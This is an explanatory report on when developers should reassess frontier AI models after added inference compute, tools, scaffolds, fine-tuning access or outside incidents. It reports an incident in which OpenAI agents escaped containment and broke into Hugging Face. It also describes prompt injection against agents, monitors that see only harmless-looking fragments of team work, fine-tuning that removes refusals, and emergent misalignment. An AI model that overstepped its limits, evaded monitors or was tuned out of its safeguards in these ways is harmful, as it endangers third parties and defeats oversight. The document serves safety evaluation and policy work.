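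Longer tasks are harder to test. AISI found that the computation a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a human would take, so a task that takes a person an hour requires millions of tokens and a week's work requires billions. At the same average rate, one attempt using 5 billion tokens would cost $1,000, and ten attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost $200,000. The runs could also take days.

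Often no available task is hard enough to show what a larger token budget would add. In May 2026, AISI still capped its narrow cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens, although it knew the cap understated what models could do. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI then built harder simulations, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported in December that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had solved the hardest simulation in every completed run.

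Evaluators can avoid this ceiling by using real software with no planted flaws. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 spend several days searching widely used programs for flaws, with many lines of investigation running in parallel. It found promising leads but never produced a complete working exploit, and OpenAI used this as evidence that the model was below the Critical level. The company thought the main obstacle was poor judgement about which leads to pursue. More copies searching in parallel might therefore not have helped, but the result covers only the inference budget OpenAI tried.

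For budgets beyond that, evaluators have to extrapolate. AISI is developing ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones, but no method is established yet. Even a rough forecast would have helped Heron's developer. If it had recorded scores of 5, 7 and 9 out of 40 in January at budgets of 1.25, 2.5 and 5 million tokens, it could have projected a gain of two tasks each time the budget doubled. That would give 15 at 40 million tokens and 19 at 160 million, just below the warning level of 20.

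The developer could then have stated in its assessment that the cyber conclusion was unlikely to hold beyond 160 million tokens. If the longer reasoning mode added in May let customers use 40 million tokens, the developer would run the 40 tasks with that many before launch. A score near 15 would support the forecast, but a score of 19 would mean that Heron was benefiting more than expected from the extra computation, and the developer should hold back the mode until it had repeated the full cyber assessment.

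## When do new tools and agent software call for a new assessment?

Without tools, a model can only produce text, however much computation it uses. In 2023, researchers connected several copies of GPT-4 to web search, a code interpreter and a robot that handles liquids. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* how the system took a single instruction such as "Synthesize Ibuprofen", worked out a procedure, wrote code for the robot and detected failures in that code. With this equipment, GPT-4 could carry out much of the work that it could otherwise at most have described, though people still did some of the handling.

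### How tools change the risk

A tool can, like the robot, let a model finish a task it could previously only describe. It can also expose the model to outside material, through which strangers can influence what the model does, and connect it to real systems, where its mistakes have consequences.

Either effect can undermine an assessment even if the weights stay the same. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the Critical level in biology if someone could connect it to equipment and have it make a regulated or novel threat without human help. Whether a model meets that description depends partly on the equipment. The framework also lists ways a developer might show that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer didn't intend, cannot cause severe harm. One is to argue that the model has no means of taking harmful actions, but a new tool may supply them.

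Web browsing lets a model gather facts scattered across many publications. It also exposes the model to instructions planted in web pages, an attack called prompt injection.

Code execution lets a model check its work and write its own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra playing puzzle games in PRO-LONG, an outside team's harness that let it run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a route finder, then added programs to handle combat and predict how patrols would move. A developer's list of the tools it supplies will therefore leave out some of the tools the model uses.

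Computer control gives a model access to software made for people, often through accounts where the user has already logged in. Persistent notes let it resume a long task, but they can also preserve a planted instruction or hold private data that an attacker could steal. In a team of agents, copies of a model divide up a job or judge each other's proposals. A monitor that reads one agent's conversation at a time might see only pieces of the work that look harmless. A team can also do damage outside a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

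### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as a new model in the same family as o3 that combines two earlier products, deep research and Operator. Deep research compiled long reports from many sources, and Operator carried out tasks in a web browser by looking at the screen. OpenAI added connections to outside services, such as Google Drive, and a terminal for running code.

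ChatGPT agent was the first product that OpenAI classed as High for biological risk, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution.

The biology results were mixed. The agent with browsing scored no higher than earlier models on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. It scored highest on a test of correcting laboratory protocols, but still below the median expert's 42 per cent. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risk, found the agent roughly level with o3 except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten such questions, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the agent, but the result still suggests that the agent was better at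 this kind of task.

OpenAI did not say whether the tools or the new training produced the gain. It described an incremental improvement on models that were already "on the cusp" of High, and argued that several small steps could together take a model over the threshold. SecureBio's results point towards the tools, since the agent did better mainly where retrieval mattered. But in several tests OpenAI compared the agent with a version of o3 that could also browse, so web access cannot be the whole explanation. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would need to test the old and new models both with and without the new tools.

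The model's closeness to the threshold probably mattered more than either cause. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports the same decision about gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of the company's next main model. Even a modest gain from a new tool can be a material change when a model is already near a threshold.

The decision also changed OpenAI's argument for releasing the product. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a forum post, pointed out that this was the first time OpenAI had relied on safeguards rather than on a lack of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI used two automated monitors, one to pick out conversations about biology and another to judge whether the content was dangerous. The monitors scanned the agent's calls to outside tools as well as users' messages and the final answers. A classifier that checked only the conversation could miss a dangerous request that the model passed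 to a tool.

### What the tests of ChatGPT agent left open

OpenAI also tested the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Using the visual browser, the agent ignored irrelevant planted instructions in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 89 per cent for the o3 version of Operator. It resisted only 67 per cent of attacks designed to make it fetch private data, compared with 75 per cent for that version of Operator. These figures are for the model alone, without the filters and user confirmations around it. They show why a developer has to repeat such tests for a new combination of tools, even if it has already tested similar ones.

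Browsing made the capability tests harder to interpret because a model could find a published solution to a hacking challenge instead of solving it. OpenAI therefore focused on results without browsing when it concluded that the agent's cyber skills were comparable to o3's. This is a sensible way to test skill, but it doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain from a model that can look up known exploits. Evaluators could avoid the problem by letting the model browse while it attempts unpublished challenges, as long as the solutions stayed secret.

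At launch, OpenAI switched off the agent's memory so that attackers could not extract private data from it. It restricted the terminal's network access mostly to downloading images and certain datasets. It also required users to watch while the agent worked on sensitive sites, such as a bank's. OpenAI said it might revisit all three limits. The original risk judgement covered a product with these limits, so it may not hold if one is removed, even though the change could look like a minor product improvement. A developer should therefore record such limits as conditions of the assessment and run a light test before lifting any of them.

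Repairs can have a similar effect. Seven outside experts found the agent weaker at tasks that required it to act than at answering questions, and OpenAI thought technical glitches and incomplete responses might be partly responsible. If so, fixing the glitches would also make the agent better at dangerous tasks. The product also apparently changed during SecureBio's testing. It began answering after one short reasoning step instead of a long series of searches and other actions, and it did worse than o3 on the affected tests.

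How much a developer reassesses should depend on which earlier results the new tool puts in doubt. A tool that only reads a public weather service gives little reason to repeat a biology study. A terminal with open network access calls for new cyber tests, and permission to send messages calls for new tests of behaviour. If the model is close to a threshold in some field and the tool helps with tasks in that field, the developer should repeat the full assessment for it.

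An evaluator can also rely more on earlier work when a model's tools have not changed. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models partly because it found no changes to affordances that were critical to the risks it examined. Cases where a developer added a powerful tool with little testing are harder to document because company policies don't require developers to publish such decisions.

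### How much can tools and scaffolds add?

Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for improvements that developers make after the initial training run. They estimated how much more training computation a model would have needed to reach the same score without the improvement:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

The gain is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the computation needed to match the improved model's score by training alone. Toolformer, a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 per cent of the computation originally used to train the model.

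The same paper also estimates the gain from LATS, a scaffold that explores many partial solutions, tests them and builds on the most promising. With LATS, GPT-3.5 did better on a programming test than GPT-4 with simple prompting. GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train, so LATS improved GPT-3.5's performance by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. But LATS also used about 80 times as much inference compute, so part of the gain came from that rather than from the software.

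These gains are larger than the fourfold growth in effective compute that once triggered a full assessment under Anthropic's policy. The comparison is rough, because a compute-equivalent gain applies to a particular test. A calculator may improve a model's arithmetic as much as a twentyfold increase in training would, without improving its hacking. Davidson and colleagues also based their estimates on other researchers' published results rather than their own experiments. They estimated a 1.2-million-fold gain for one method of improving mathematical skill, and acknowledged that some of their figures seemed implausibly high.

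Later measurements differ on how much the choice of scaffold matters. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding products with METR's own simpler scaffolds. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before carrying out the best.

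Neither commercial product was clearly better than the agent software it was compared with. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how far chance could explain the differences. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, about as often as expected if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

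This comparison is weakened because METR's tasks involved no human help, whereas people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex while they work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was there to respond. The products might therefore have a larger advantage when an attacker is steering them. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical forum post, argued that better harnesses accounted for much of the recent improvement in real-world use.

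Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also found larger effects when they examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public index of agents' accuracy and cost. They concluded that in some cases it made nearly as much sense to ask which scaffold someone was using as which model. The studies may disagree partly because they used different baselines. METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well, whereas a poor scaffold can make a good model perform below its ability.

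### One model, two harnesses

A clear example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Humans can solve all the games, and the score takes account of how many moves a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026.

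The harnesses differed in what Astra could remember. The Standard harness let it carry forward notes that it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue. The two headline scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap was large at every level:

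| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Across the games and effort levels where both harnesses succeeded, the adapter also used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

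OpenAI had noticed the problem two months earlier with another model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ChatGPT and Codex already used both settings, so the lower score understated what customers could get from the model.

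The games have fixed rules and closed goals and do not test hacking or biology, so the gap does not show that Astra is dangerous or that the Provider Adapter makes it more dangerous. AISI found that earlier models lost track of their work during long cyberattacks, so good memory might help there too. But the effect could be much smaller than in the games, and a developer would have to run cyber tests in both harnesses to find out.

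The result is also only weak evidence that outsiders will discover methods unknown to the developer, because OpenAI designed the features that made the difference. It better supports testing a model with the software customers will use.

Changing the harness can also distort a comparison with the reference version. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, because only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, still a very large improvement. A developer should keep the harness the same to measure how much a model has changed, but use the best harness available to estimate the risk, so it may need to run the test both ways.

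### Scaffolds built by outsiders

Outsiders can publish a new scaffold at any time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an earlier competition, describes many entrants that used refinement loops, in which a program repeatedly produces a solution, gets feedback and revises it. Some of these loops ran on top of commercial AI systems and improved their results without changing the weights.

Good elicitation before release may already capture much of what new scaffolds would add. OpenAI tests models with the "best presently-available scaffolds". METR's results give this approach some support, because two heavily developed products did no better than METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. If most competent scaffolds give similar results, a new one is unlikely to raise a well-tested model's score much.

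A better scaffold may become available within months. Davidson and colleagues found that researchers often improved on earlier methods and combined several of them for a larger gain. Google acknowledges that others may put much more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than it puts into assessing them. Evaluators have a few weeks before a release, while outsiders can keep working for as long as the model is available.

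Pre-release testing therefore covers later scaffolds only if the capability they add stays within the safety margin. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggested a buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches a dangerous level. Google's alert thresholds are similarly meant to give warning if a model might reach a capability threshold before its next assessment. Google may adjust these alert thresholds or test more often if progress is faster than expected.

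Neither Google nor OpenAI has a firm rule that a better scaffold triggers a new assessment. Google checks later versions of a model after a post-training run, but an outsider can build a scaffold without one. OpenAI monitors new elicitation techniques and promises to reassess its *evaluations* as needed, which could improve the tests for its next model without repeating them on a model already in use. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework allows for a light test if the company has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed, but a new scaffold would lead to that test only if someone noticed it.

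A developer could look for strong public scaffolds every few months and run its light test with the best of them. This would take relatively little work, because the tasks and the earlier scores already exist. For a model with public weights, the developer could still use the results to inform its next release, but it could not withdraw the copies that people had already downloaded.

Suppose that in February, before Heron's developer has changed anything, a hobbyist publishes a scaffold in which one copy of Heron maps a network, another writes exploits and a third keeps notes. With this scaffold, Heron solves 15 of the 40 break-in tasks instead of 9, which puts it five tasks below the warning level of 20 rather than eleven. That is enough to justify a full cyber assessment, though the developer need not repeat its biology tests unless the scaffold also affects those results or bypasses the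 safeguards. When the developer prepares to add web browsing in April, it should test browsing inside the hobbyist's scaffold as well as its own, because an attacker could combine browsing with the hobbyist's scaffold.

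## What changes when customers can fine-tune the model?

A customer with fine-tuning access can change the model's weights, whereas a scaffold leaves them unchanged. Each training run produces a new version of the model, so one release can become thousands of versions that did not exist when the developer assessed it.

### How hosted fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads example conversations, each with a prompt and the answer the model should give. The provider trains a copy of the model to make such answers more likely, then lets the customer use that copy through its API. The customer never receives the weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, and the only training setting they could choose was the number of passes through their data.

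In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, and the provider runs the training. The grader is a rule for scoring each answer, and can be another model. OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, suggests starting with a few dozen to a few hundred prompts and gives a maximum of 50,000. The customer only needs to know how to recognise a good answer, not how to produce one. This matters in cybersecurity, where it is often easy to check whether an attack worked.

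The provider of a fine-tuning service keeps the weights, so it can test a tuned model, monitor its use and withdraw it. It also carries most of the responsibility. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defences against harmful fine-tuning, assigns the provider "complete responsibility for ensuring safety" in such a service. Under EU guidelines, few customers would train a model enough to become providers themselves.

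### Lost refusals and added skill

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards or make it better at something dangerous, and each risk needs its own test.

The biology conclusion for Heron, the invented model, relied partly on trained refusals. Once customers can fine-tune the model, they can train those refusals away, so the January evidence about them no longer holds. The red-teamers never tested the classifier without the refusals.

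The cyber conclusion was based on Heron's lack of capability, and it may still hold after fine-tuning. OpenAI tells customers that reinforcement fine-tuning cannot improve a model at a task it never solves, because training needs some good answers to reinforce. Heron solves 9 of the 40 break-in tasks. A customer could probably train it to solve those more reliably, along with some others it now solves only occasionally, but it might still fail the hardest tasks.

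A model that fails a task in all ten attempts may still succeed once in fifty, and training can reinforce that rare success. A grader can also award partial credit, so the model can improve at a task before it has ever completed it. The cyber conclusion therefore holds only if Heron's distance from the threshold is greater than the skill that training could add. The developer can estimate that added skill by training a copy of Heron.

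### The evidence on weakened refusals

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 and compared how the models answered 330 harmful requests before and after. A very small amount of harmful training data removed most refusals, including those of requests unlike the ones in the data. Training examples with no openly harmful content could have much the same effect.

Fine-tuning on ordinary datasets that developers use to make models more helpful also weakened refusals, though less severely. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting part of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with it. A customer could therefore weaken a model's safeguards without intending to or noticing.

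Those models are old, and developers have improved safety training since. But the basic result still held in August 2025, when OpenAI researchers used further training to remove almost all refusals of unsafe requests from one of the company's own reasoning models before its release. The model kept its general abilities. Researchers were still proposing new defences in late 2026.

### Emergent misalignment

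A second problem is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In early work on this, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested how widely emergent misalignment occurs. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave each resulting model 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

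Models trained on correct advice stayed well behaved, while those trained on incorrect advice became broadly misaligned. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, and they are also harder for a provider to spot when screening training data. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree.

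Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned in several fields. The grader gave only a score and never showed the model an example of bad behaviour, so a customer with a badly designed grader might cause the problem by accident.

Most customers, however, don't deliberately train on wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the tuned one had become slightly incoherent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping the training early avoided it in most cases and kept more than 90 per cent of the improvement at the intended task. But the effect was stronger in larger models, and both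 affected families had more than 200 billion parameters (individual weights), so the low overall rate gives a frontier developer little reassurance.

Evidence is mixed on whether further training can repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 good examples completely removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, as measured by their test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers added a coding system prompt that resembled the original training data, the model was still substantially misaligned on two of eight questions.

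A provider should therefore test a tuned model with prompts like those in the customer's data as well as with a standard set. The provider already holds the data, so it can automate this. It can also check the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", that distinguished misaligned models from normal ones and sometimes appeared before the models' answers showed misalignment.

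### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Anyone who downloads them can fine-tune them without oversight, and OpenAI cannot withdraw them or add safeguards later. The company therefore tried to find out before release how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps several million dollars to spend on computing, who could train an existing model further but could not build an equally good one from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's reinforcement learning system. They first rewarded an open-weight model for complying with unsafe requests, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another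 in cybersecurity.

| | Biology version | Cybersecurity version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Web browsing, expert biology data, finding errors in laboratory protocols | 264 hacking challenges, with a terminal and a browser |
| Effect | Large gains on some tests | Slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the others | No better on any test |
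| Main remaining weakness | Below experts at correcting protocols | Solved none of five simulated network attacks without hints |

OpenAI chose o3 for comparison because it had already judged o3 to be below the High level in both fields. It also compared the biology version with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before its extra training. SecureBio's outside tests were less favourable to OpenAI's case than OpenAI's internal tests, and the biology version scored about the same as o3 on them on average.

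On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the biology gains to the loss of refusals and the browsing tool, so an attacker might get much of the benefit without collecting specialist data.

The original model never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon, and training on hacking challenges did little to correct them. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level ones. A newer model without those weaknesses might gain much more from the same training, so this result is a poor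 guide to what fine-tuning would add to a frontier model of late 2026.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

The second conclusion depends on which models are already available. Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, two of the open models used for comparison, came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss and made it look less exceptional. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could still push open models to the High level, so they argue that developers should also consider a model's absolute level of risk.

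### What the reviewers criticised

Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations on the method before release. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. For example, it added training data on correcting protocols and a new test of that skill based on unpublished protocols. It declined to rerun every test with a scaffold that picks the best of several answers, because it expected little further gain.

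In the most important criticism, METR (2025) asked OpenAI to state clearly what results would put a model at the High level. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology internally in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore see that the tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close it came to the High level.

METR also pointed out how much depended on one test, ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors in laboratory protocols. o3 had already passed the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. An early version of ProtocolQA overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI had to correct it and rerun it on all the models. Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests did not.

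The review was narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights, and it was not asked to consider the possibility that a well-funded company would retrain the model for legitimate biology and then publish the result for others to build on.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may not have reached the worst case. Their datasets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the dangerous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

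The study is still a useful guide for hosted services. Their customers normally have less freedom than the study's hypothetical attacker, who could choose any training method and had no provider checking the results. If a developer's own unrestricted training leaves a model well below a threshold, customers are unlikely to train it past that threshold.

### Providers' controls and their limits

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service automatically screens a customer's data before training, then tests the tuned model in 13 categories of harmful content, including harassment, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If the model fails too many examples in any category, OpenAI blocks its use. A customer who pauses a job gets a working copy of the partly trained model, which also goes through safety screening.

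None of the 13 categories measures skill in biology or hacking. A tuned model could become much better at finding software flaws and still pass, as long as it didn't produce the listed kinds of content. The categories also don't cover deceiving users or exceeding instructions, so they could miss some of the behaviour that worries researchers who study emergent misalignment. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations, but a malicious customer will not report the results.

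Screening the data has a different weakness. Data that looks harmless can still weaken safeguards, as Qi and colleagues found and *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) repeats. A provider that discovers the damage afterwards may not know which examples caused it or how they changed the model, which makes repair difficult. Reinforcement fine-tuning at least gives the provider a grader to inspect as well as the data, and the grader shows what the customer wants the model to do.

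A provider can also limit who may train a model. Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* reported that OpenAI restricted reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to verified organisations when it made the service generally available. Verification deters people who want to stay anonymous, but it does not prevent accidental damage. A provider could also exclude fields such as virology if its screening were good enough to recognise them.

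Some newer defences act during fine-tuning or before it. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several methods that a provider could add to its service with little overhead. Mixing selected safety examples into the customer's data worked best overall, reducing emergent misalignment while still letting the model learn the customer's task. The defence in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* strengthens a model before any customer trains it, so the provider doesn't need to see the customer's data. A developer that relies on either kind of defence should try to defeat it through the real service, as it would with any other safeguard.

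### Which models can customers still fine-tune?

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. In May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the platform, and in July it cut off those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

The platform had already fallen behind OpenAI's best models. In June 2026 the customer guide listed only o4-mini, released in April 2025, for reinforcement fine-tuning. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* noted that supervised fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1.

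After the platform closes, customers can keep using their tuned models until OpenAI retires the base model. The retirement date for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is 14 January 2027. Until then, OpenAI has reason to respond if someone discovers a new problem with tuned versions.

Customers may also be able to fine-tune a model through another company. In May 2026, Microsoft offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini on its Azure cloud service and listed GPT-5 as a private preview for selected customers. OpenAI treats GPT-5's reasoning version as High capability in biology, so any loss of refusals would matter more for that model than for o4-mini. The company offering fine-tuning may not be the one that originally assessed the model, so the two would need to agree on who repeats the tests.

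The gpt-oss model card reports fine-tuning tests in detail, but OpenAI ran them on a model whose weights anyone could download. For a hosted service, a system card would also need to report whether the provider's screening and other controls stopped the same fine-tuning.

### One assessment or a test of every tuned model?

A developer could fully assess the model once, when it opens fine-tuning access, or test every model that customers produce. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework names fine-tuning access as a possible reason to reassess, which favours the first option. The argument for that option is strongest for dangerous skills, because a worst-case experiment like the one on gpt-oss estimates what the most capable customer could achieve. The developer need not repeat it for every customer that trains a model for a routine task such as sorting invoices.

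A single assessment is less reliable for refusals and behaviour, because the damage from fine-tuning depends on what each customer uploads. It also goes out of date if the developer offers a new model snapshot for fine-tuning, adds reinforcement fine-tuning to a service that offered only supervised fine-tuning, or lets customers use much more data.

Testing every tuned model catches problems with particular data, and OpenAI's 13-category check shows that a provider can automate such tests. Dangerous-capability tests cost more. AISI reported an average of $10 per run for its short hacking tasks. At that price, five attempts at each of Heron's 40 break-in tasks would cost $2,000 per tuned model, or $2 million for 1,000 models. Microsoft pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when its training costs reach $5,000, so the test could add 40 per cent or more to a customer's bill.

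It makes sense for the developer to run the worst-case experiment before it opens fine-tuning access, then give every tuned model a cheap test of refusals and behaviour, including some prompts that resemble the customer's data. It can keep the expensive capability tests for models whose data or grader involves a dangerous field. If many customers train similar models, it could test one from each group, though it might then miss an unusual one.

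For Heron, the developer would train two copies in May, before offering the service in June. It would remove the refusals from one and ask red-teamers to break through with only the classifier to stop them. If they succeeded, the biology safeguards would not be adequate for a model that customers can tune. It would train the other on break-in tasks that are not among the 40, using the new snapshot with browsing and longer reasoning switched on. Suppose the second copy solves 23 of the 40, above the warning level of 20, while the untuned model solves 17 under the same conditions. The developer could still let customers tune Heron for office work, but only if its screening reliably rejected attempts to train the model to hack. Otherwise it would have to add cyber safeguards that don't depend on the weights, or keep the service closed.

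## Which outside reports and incidents should reopen an assessment?

An assessment can turn out to be wrong even if nobody changes the model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on what developers should do when a released model proves dangerous, gives several reasons why testing before release will miss some risks. Testers cannot try everything a general-purpose model might do. Some problems take time to develop, and others appear only when the model interacts with other systems or when attackers find a use that nobody foresaw.

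Under the EU code, serious incidents and signs that an assessment was inaccurate are grounds for a new one. Developers still have to decide which of the many claims about their models justify the work of reassessment.

### Where the evidence comes from

An incident shows what a model did in conditions its testers had not planned, but the first accounts are often incomplete. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Its AI-generated summary names only one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Five weeks later, OpenAI attributed most of the attack to a different model. Developers can find incidents in a register, but they need records of what each model did to tell which assessment is in doubt.

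Reports of misuse come from a developer's own monitoring, security firms and journalists. They show that someone used the model to cause harm, but not always that the model made much difference. A criminal might have done as well with a search engine or an older model, so the developer has to compare what people can do with and without the model.

Government institutes and independent evaluators usually describe their methods, which makes their results easier to check. The results can also help a developer interpret an incident. For example, AISI had found that models such as Sol were increasingly able to sustain long cyber operations in simulations, and OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement on the Hugging Face attack that these capabilities seemed to carry over to the real world.

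Better testing methods can change a model's results even when there has been no new incident. On 22 September, OpenAI added results to the system card for GPT-6 Astra because it had updated some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A new way to elicit capabilities, such as the hobbyist's scaffold that raised Heron's score from 9 break-in tasks to 15, should also reopen an assessment.

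A discovery about one model is also evidence about others of similar size and training. If a rival's model with roughly Heron's general abilities turned out to be able to attack a company network, Heron's developer should check whether its own tests missed the same skill. A developer can get even better evidence of this kind from its own unreleased models.

### How much should one report count?

A developer can weigh a report by considering how likely it would be to appear if the model were above the capability threshold, and how likely if it were below. The ratio of the two shows how far to revise the original estimate:

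new odds = old odds × (likelihood of the report if above ÷ likelihood of the report if below)

Suppose Heron's January assessment left a 5 per cent chance that the model was above the cyber threshold, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A report that is four times as likely if Heron is above the threshold as if it is below raises the odds to 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4 ÷ 23, or about 17 per cent. A report that is 20 times as likely raises the odds to 20 to 19, which is a probability of about 51 per cent.

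A vague forum post that Heron is good at hacking has a ratio close to 1, because people write such things about every model. A full record of Heron breaking into a well-defended system without help might have a ratio of 20 or more. The answer also depends on how confident the developer was to begin with:

| Chance at release that the model is above the threshold | After a report 4 times likelier if it is above | After a report 20 times likelier |
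|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 17% | 51% |
| 10% | 31% | 69% |

The developer should therefore write down its estimate at release. If it waits until a damaging report arrives, it can always decide that it was already so confident that the report makes little difference.

It should also choose in advance how high the probability must rise before it acts. Suppose it runs a light test at 10 per cent and a full assessment at 50 per cent. If the probability starts at 5 per cent, a report must be about twice as likely to appear if Heron is above the threshold as if Heron is below it to trigger the light test. It must be 19 times as likely to trigger the full assessment.

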